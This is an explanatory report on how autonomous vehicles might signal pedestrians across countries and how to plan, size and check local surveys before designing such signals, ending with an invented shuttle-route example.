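Spoken signals have the same language problem, and pedestrians may misinterpret other sounds. Deb thought that participants had taken the beep as a warning rather than an invitation to cross. Wesseling points out that drivers in China routinely honk to announce their presence, while Germans keep the horn for danger, so a beeping car could alarm people in Mannheim and go unnoticed in Shanghai. Sound is still worth testing because pedestrians who can't see the car can't use a visual display.

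Designers must also decide whether the car should describe its own behaviour ("I brake, I see you") or advise the pedestrian ("You can cross"). Most respondents in the three-country survey preferred the car to describe itself, with 58% choosing this in China, 61% in the United States and 63% in Germany. The gap between Germany and China is about 5 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so the countries may agree or may differ modestly. (The summary of the dissertation describes the preferred messages as framed from the road user's point of view, which reverses the wording of the question. The question is the safer guide.)

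This preference seems to conflict with Deb's results, in which the highest-rated car signalled that it was "safe to cross". The difference may arise because the two studies had different American participants, but people may also prefer "I brake" on a questionnaire and still want to be told they can cross when they are standing at the kerb. "I brake" has a practical advantage in any country, because an AV can detect whether it is braking but can't guarantee that the rest of the road is safe.

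Countries differed more over what else the car should tell pedestrians. Messages saying that the car was giving way or had detected the pedestrian were popular overall. The car's current speed was among the most wanted items in China but among the least wanted in Germany and the United States. Wesseling takes this difference as the strongest argument for adapting the content of messages to each country. That is a reasonable argument about what people would like, but the survey did not test how people cross a road while reading a car's speed.

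### One signal for every country, or one for each

A common signal could help tourists, whom an AV can't distinguish from locals. The BMW simulator team points out that a European who knows a model from home might be confused if it behaved differently in China. A common signal would also spare manufacturers from building different hardware for each market, and cars could cross borders without changing their signals. Road signs are a precedent, since travellers understand many of them without knowing the local language.

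Differences between brands could cause the same confusion within a single city. In an online survey of German and Chinese respondents, Wesseling found that adding branding affected how well people recognized the symbols. The Chinese respondents were more open to branded signals, but Wesseling recommends leaving branding out of a universal design. Carmakers may resist, because buyers recognize a brand partly by its cars' lights.

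The argument for local signals is that people interpret a signal through what they already know. A slow pulse that Germans read as yielding seemed like a warning to people in Shanghai. The Chinese results for the parking lot suggest that the places where a signal is needed may also differ. Wesseling proposes a compromise in which every car has the same hardware and local software controls what it shows. The car would show nothing in clear situations, use coloured symbols in unclear ones and add sound in emergencies.

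On present evidence, one common symbol for yielding looks like a better starting point than a separate design for each country. The walking figure did well in the United States, Germany and China, and there is little evidence that any signal helps in one country and fails in another. But Deb and Wesseling both tested the figure only on cars that stopped, so no participant could have been hit. A safety test would need to include cars that sometimes keep going and analyze American and Chinese participants together.

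The law may settle some of these questions first. Wesseling notes that regulations restrict the use of traffic-light colours on vehicles. UN Regulation No. 48, which the European Union and Japan apply, does not allow a car to shine a red light forwards if it could cause confusion, so a red hand on the front bumper would be hard to get approved. This may not matter much, because people read the white hand poorly in the BMW simulator. The United States and China have their own lighting standards.

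The best-known approvals are for lights that show only that a car is driving itself, not whether it has detected a pedestrian or will stop. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved its turquoise marker lights. California's approval was for test cars, initially for two years, and Nevada's was for production cars from the 2026 model year. The lights may make little difference at a crossing, since Lyu and colleagues found that labelling a car as self-driving did not affect young Chinese adults' decisions.

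International standards documents don't require manufacturers to use the same signal to show that a vehicle is yielding. A company that wants to use the walking figure in Nevada, Germany and China would have to meet three sets of lighting rules. Approval for a turquoise lamp in one of these places would not cover a symbol in any of them.

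## Planning a local survey before designing the system

Reusing American findings is free and sometimes adequate. Surveying local pedestrians first is worth paying for only if they differ from the Americans surveyed, the difference would change the design, and a survey can detect it before the design is fixed.

### When a survey could change anything

Differences between populations may have little to do with culture. Deb's and Nutt's American samples gave different average scores even though both were recruited from the same website. A company launching in Ohio therefore has some of the same problem as one launching in Lyon, because the survey figure it relies on comes from other people at another time.

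A difference between local and American attitudes would change only some design decisions. The car must brake for a person in the road whatever that person thinks of it. But Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, argues that an AV can't give way every time, because its journeys would take too long. It has to negotiate who goes first, which requires predicting what local people will do. Deb, Rahman and colleagues (2018), in *Pedestrians' Receptivity Toward Fully Automated Vehicles*, want researchers to study pedestrians' needs and pass the results to manufacturers and regulators. Such research would help more with designing how the car negotiates than how it brakes.

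A survey is most useful for decisions the company can't easily change later, such as building a bus stop, putting a loudspeaker on 500 cars or signing a contract. It is less useful for deciding how many seconds a stopped car waits before moving off, because engineers can start with a cautious setting, watch what happens and update the software.

### Whether people do what they say

Critics of surveys object that stated intentions predict behaviour poorly. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* summarizes a meta-analysis by Webb and Sheeran (2006) in which experiments that produced medium-to-large changes in intention changed behaviour by only 0.36 standard deviations. A company whose advertising campaign raises pedestrians' stated willingness to cross should therefore expect a smaller change in how they actually cross. But predicting behaviour from existing intentions is a different task, and there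 is more direct evidence on how well pedestrians describe their own crossing.

For *Pedestrian Risk Taking while Road Crossing*, Papadimitriou, Lassarre and Yannis (2016) asked 75 people in Athens how often they crossed mid-block, away from a junction. A researcher then followed each of them on eight short walks in ordinary traffic. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows how many answers would have matched behaviour if the two had been unrelated.

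| Type of road | Said they cross mid-block at least sometimes (%) | Did so at least once (%) | Answers that matched behaviour (%) | Matches expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 56 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| Main or secondary | 89 | 64 | 66 | 59 |
| Minor or residential | 99 | 49 | 33 | 34 |

In the study by Papadimitriou and colleagues, pedestrians' survey answers matched their behavior little better than chance would, although the researchers conclude that most people behave as they say they do. On minor roads, the answers did not predict who would cross mid-block. On major roads, 12 of the 31 people who said they never cross mid-block did so (39%), compared with 24 of the 40 who said they sometimes do (60%).

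Some of the mismatch comes from the test. Each person crossed a major road only twice, so someone who crosses mid-block a quarter of the time would have a 56% chance (0.75²) of not doing so that day. People may also be more careful when a researcher is walking behind them.

For most design decisions, the group total matters more than what each person did. On major roads, the predicted and actual totals were close because people who were bolder than they said roughly balanced people who were more careful. On minor roads, people mostly overstated their willingness to cross mid-block, so a company that trusted the answers would have expected twice as many mid-block crossers as there were. Nobody could have known from the questionnaire alone which roads the totals would be accurate for.

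People are probably better at reporting a crossing they have just made. *Assessing crossing and communication behavior of pedestrians at urban streets* compared 644 self-reports with video of pedestrians encountering a research vehicle. Agreement was substantial on whether they had crossed or gestured, and somewhat lower on whether they had looked at the vehicle. These pedestrians were following study instructions, so they had good reason to remember what they did.

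Hulse's London study is the closest to this question. The 267 survey respondents did not think pedestrians were less vulnerable around AVs than around vehicles with human drivers. Hulse also observed 330 cases of people crossing near or passing driverless shuttles in a shared space. People who were bold at first became less so, and most gave way when passing. The survey and the observations involved different people, but both suggested that pedestrians weren't taking undue risks. A survey can evidently get the general direction right, but it shouldn't be the only source for a number in the car's software.

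### Opinions that change after launch

A survey taken the year before launch can still be useful even if people's attitudes change once the cars arrive. The company has to launch among people as they are, and misunderstandings may be most likely in the first weeks. A company that expects wary pedestrians can start on easier streets and add harder ones later.

Attitudes may also change little over time. In Pittsburgh, approval of AV testing barely moved in two years, despite a fatal AV crash in Arizona. The earlier survey provided the baseline needed to see this.

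### Skipping the fieldwork

International surveys are expensive, and Lyberg, Pennell and colleagues (2021), in *AAPOR/WAPOR Task Force Report on Quality in Comparative Surveys*, think the cost is one reason researchers neglect quality. A company with three months left may be tempted to simulate the respondents with a language model.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, gave two models a description of each real respondent to a survey of 30 European countries and had them predict the answers to 42 questions. Without the name of the country, the models' averages were unrelated to the real national averages (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the name raised the correlation to 0.52, but adding more personal details did not consistently improve it. The models apparently applied the same general assumptions about a country to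 everyone in it. Averaging the real results from neighbouring countries gave more accurate national figures than any version of the models.

Both models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and today's best models may do better. But to find out, the company would need real local answers, and it was trying to avoid the expense of collecting them. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) adds that good average results across countries are limited evidence about poorly represented countries or languages.

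Simulated pedestrians have a related weakness. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Japan cross in front of a real AV, then showed video of the task to 20 AI personas modelled on them. Average crossing times were almost the same, at 5.25 and 5.07 seconds, but the personas were overconfident and varied too little. The lack of variation matters because a car has to wait for the slowest people too. Gui and colleagues suggest using personas to prepare field studies, which seems right. Some researchers they interviewed also suggested simulating children, older people and people with disabilities, but a company would have the least real data on these groups to check the results against.

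### From the decision to the questions

The team should start by writing down the decision the survey will inform, the options, and which answers would lead to each option. Lyberg and colleagues similarly recommend a plan that links every survey question to a research question. Without a plan, a team tends to ask too many questions and then build what it had already planned, whatever the results. A team is at risk of this if nobody can name a result that would change the design.

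The decision then determines what to measure. A company worried about standoffs at crossings needs the interaction statements and a scenario in which people imagine crossing. A company worried about local opposition needs the safety statements, which best predicted local acceptance in Deb's survey. A company choosing between two lights needs an experiment. If a team has picked the wrong measure, it may notice in the pilot that people's scores are unrelated to what they say they would do at the crossing.

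The wording needs testing in interviews, where people answer aloud and explain what they took each question to mean. "What were you picturing?" is a good follow-up. If half of them pictured someone in the driver's seat, the description of the vehicle has failed, even if every answer looks sensible. Teams often test questions on colleagues, who know what the words are supposed to mean, so unclear wording goes unnoticed until it leads to skipped questions and an unusual number of neutral answers in the main survey. Lyberg and colleagues also advise adding notes on the intended meaning of key terms, so that translators don't have to guess.

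Deb's survey asked people to imagine crossing at a crosswalk without signals. If local people mostly cross between parked vans, or local drivers ignore zebra crossings, the local questionnaire should describe that. But changing the scene makes the answers harder to compare with American ones, so it is worth including both the original scene and a local one.

Each scene also needs a version that differs only in having a human driver. Hulse describes a Canadian virtual-reality experiment by Farooq and colleagues (2018) that also varied who had priority. Participants encountered human-driven cars where pedestrians did not have priority, and AVs where they had been told that they did, so their preference for AVs could have been a preference for having priority. Swapping the vehicles would show whether participants preferred the AVs or the crossings where they had priority.

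### Asking the people who walk

A sample that represents the adults in a city does not necessarily represent the people at its crossings. About 60% of Deb's respondents walked for less than 30 minutes a day. Suppose that half the adults in a city cross two roads a day and 60% of them would wait for an AV to pass, while the other half cross ten roads and 30% would wait. The share who would wait is:

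Per person: (60 + 30) / 2 = 45%

Per crossing: (2 × 60 + 10 × 30) / 12 = 35%

A car on the street encounters the 35%. A survey can produce either figure, provided it asks how often people cross roads.

The team will need to deliberately recruit older people and non-drivers. Holland and Hill studied what predicts crossing intentions in four adult age groups because accident statistics differ by age and gender (*The effect of age, gender and driver status on pedestrians' intentions*). In China, Qu and colleagues found that non-drivers were more concerned about AVs than drivers were. An online panel will probably include too few older people. The team can check this by comparing the ages of its respondents with the ages of people counted at the crossings.

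An ordinary sample will include too few people with impaired sight to draw conclusions about them. If they make up 3% of adults, a survey of 237 people will include about seven. They need a separate study, with spoken questions and recruitment through local organisations. Designers have overlooked them before. Deb points out that an early light-strip prototype was not studied with visually disabled pedestrians, and that a car with a smiling display had no sound for them.

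Recruiting from Mechanical Turk, Deb's original source, would make a new survey look more comparable to Deb's than it is. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports a study that flagged about 16% of 400 Mechanical Turk responses as possibly written by chatbots. The figure for 12 other companies was below 1%. The survey company Prolific funded the study, and outsiders can't check its detection tool. The flagged answers were poor, so the study's lead author suspects they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than modern chatbots.

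If 16% of responses were random, including the respondent's gender, the American gap of 0.56 points between men and women on interaction would shrink to 0.84 × 0.56, or 0.47. Fake responses that seem coherent would be harder to notice than random ones. The abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) describes an artificial respondent built by political scientist Sean Westwood, who concludes that a coherent answer no longer proves a human gave it. Attention checks like Deb's are therefore not enough. Recruiting some respondents face to face at crossings gives the team answers to compare with the online ones.

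Finally, the survey should record respondents' exposure to AVs. It should ask separately whether they have ridden in an AV, crossed in front of one or followed news about them, and whether anyone was in the driver's seat when they rode in or crossed in front of one. If people who have only read about AVs give the same answers to these questions as people who encounter them every day, the questions are too vague.

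### How many people to ask

Take 0.35 points, the American gap between urban and rural respondents on safety, as the smallest difference worth acting on. A standard deviation of 1.3 is typical of Deb's subscales. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.35 between two countries, at the usual 0.05 threshold, each country needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.3 / 0.35)² = about 217 people

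The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 limits the risk of missing a real difference to 20%.

If a company surveys only 60 people in each country and finds a difference of 0.30 with a p-value of 0.21, it cannot conclude that the countries do not differ or that the American finding transfers. A survey this small has only a 31% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.35, so it would probably miss one. The 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.77, which includes both no difference and a difference twice as large as the one that matters.

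Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

To show that a level transfers, researchers have to test the opposite claim. They assume that the countries differ by at least 0.35 and see whether the data rule this out in both directions. This procedure is called two one-sided tests, and in practice it means checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −0.35 and 0.35. If the countries are truly equal, an 80% chance of passing requires:

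n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × (1.3 / 0.35)² = about 237 people per country

If the true difference is 0.1 instead of zero, the chance of passing with 237 people falls to about 66%. A company that expects a small difference needs a larger sample.

Lakens describes four possible outcomes from looking for a difference and testing for equivalence in the same data. These invented results illustrate them.

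| People per country | Difference found | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | −0.12 to 0.22 | Close enough to reuse the American level |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.33 to 0.67 | Different, and perhaps by enough to matter |
| 600 | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.33 | 0.06 to 0.30 | Different, but by too little to matter |
| 60 | 0.30 | −0.17 to 0.77 | −0.09 to 0.69 | Undecided |

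Comparing an association between two countries takes more people than comparing an average. For example, testing whether the gap between men and women is the same in both countries involves four averages instead of two. Detecting a 0.35-point difference between the gaps takes about 868 people per country, half of them women.

All these numbers assume that the team draws people independently. Interviewers usually stand at a crossing and approach whoever comes by, and people at the same crossing tend to have similar views. If 5% of the variation in answers lies between crossings and interviewers question 20 people at each, the required sample grows by a factor of:

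1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

The 217 becomes about 423, and the 237 becomes about 462. Visiting more crossings and questioning fewer people at each would reduce the increase.

Weighting raises the numbers too, because a few people's answers then count for a lot. Suppose that over-60s are 30% of local pedestrians but only 10% of the sample. Each of them has to count three times, and the required sample grows by a factor of:

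0.30² / 0.10 + 0.70² / 0.90 = 1.44

After accounting for clustering and weighting, the company needs roughly 610 people to detect a difference, or 670 to show that any difference is too small to matter. A larger sample won't fix a bad translation, so the team still has to test for measurement invariance.

### Going back after launch

Measuring change takes fewer people if the company surveys the same group twice. If their answers before and after have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 0.35-point change takes about 109 people, compared with 217 in each of two separate samples. Some will drop out, so the company should start with more. Those who stay may be the ones who like AVs, which would bias the result. The team can check for this by comparing the first answers of the people who stayed with those of the people who left.

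Surveying a second city without AVs helps separate the effect of the launch from that of the news. If receptivity falls by 0.3 in both cities after a widely reported crash, the local launch probably didn't cause the drop.

The team also needs to film crossings, ideally before launch with ordinary traffic and again afterwards with both ordinary and autonomous vehicles. It can then compare the share of people who step out before the car has stopped with the share who said they would. Interviewers can stop some pedestrians on the far side and ask what they just did. In *Pedestrians Receptivity in Autonomous Vehicles*, Deb, Hudson and colleagues (2018) used virtual reality to record how often people looked at the AV while crossing and how often they stopped after setting off. These movements varied with how receptive people said they were, so they might help check survey answers on real streets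 too.

Cameras at a crossing don't record people who avoid it. Hulse describes a street in Ashford, England, that pedestrians shared with drivers, where many people walked around the edge to keep away from the cars. Film of the middle of the street would have shown only the confident pedestrians. If the number of pedestrians falls at a junction after AVs arrive but not on nearby streets, some people may be avoiding the junction.

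### A shuttle company with an American result

This example is invented, except for the averages by age, which are Deb's. A company that runs driverless shuttles in an American town has won a contract in a European port city. It must choose a route by March, when the city starts building the stops. The short route goes through the old town and has 14 crossings without traffic lights. The long route stays on streets with traffic lights and takes six minutes longer.

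Before its American launch, the company surveyed 600 residents, who averaged 3.6 on the interaction subscale, and a route like the short one works well there. In a nearby suburb where the average was 0.35 lower, pedestrians and shuttles waited for each other so often that the shuttles could not keep to their timetable. The company's best evidence for a threshold comes from this one suburb, so it is weak.

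Reusing the American result is quicker, but it relies on the port city being within 0.35 points of the American town, and the company has no evidence for that.

Adjusting the result for age takes an afternoon. In the port city, 15% of adults are aged 18 to 30, 25% are 31 to 45, and 60% are older:

0.15 × 3.80 + 0.25 × 3.35 + 0.60 × 3.37 = 3.43

The age mix in Deb's sample, which resembles the American town's, gives 3.53. The older population therefore lowers the estimate by 0.1, from 3.6 to 3.5, and the short route is still the better choice. The adjustment also assumes that 60-year-olds in the port feel the same way as American 60-year-olds, which is much of what the company needs to find out.

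That leaves collecting new data. Because the company already has 600 American answers, it needs fewer local ones to test for equivalence:

1 / n = 2 / 237 − 1 / 600, so n = 148

Clustering and weighting roughly double the number of interviews needed, so the company pays for 300. They take ten weeks and cost far less than moving the stops would.

The local average is 3.15, 0.45 below the American one, with a 90% interval from 0.25 to 0.65 below. People in the port are less confident, but the gap could be smaller or larger than 0.35. (An average of 3.55 would have given an interval from 0.25 below to 0.15 above, and the company could have reused the American result.) Translation might explain part of the gap. In film of the old town, however, few drivers stop at the 14 crossings and most people wait for a clear road.

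The company has the stops built on the long route. It also runs one shuttle without passengers through the old town and films what people do in front of it, in time for the contract renewal in two years.
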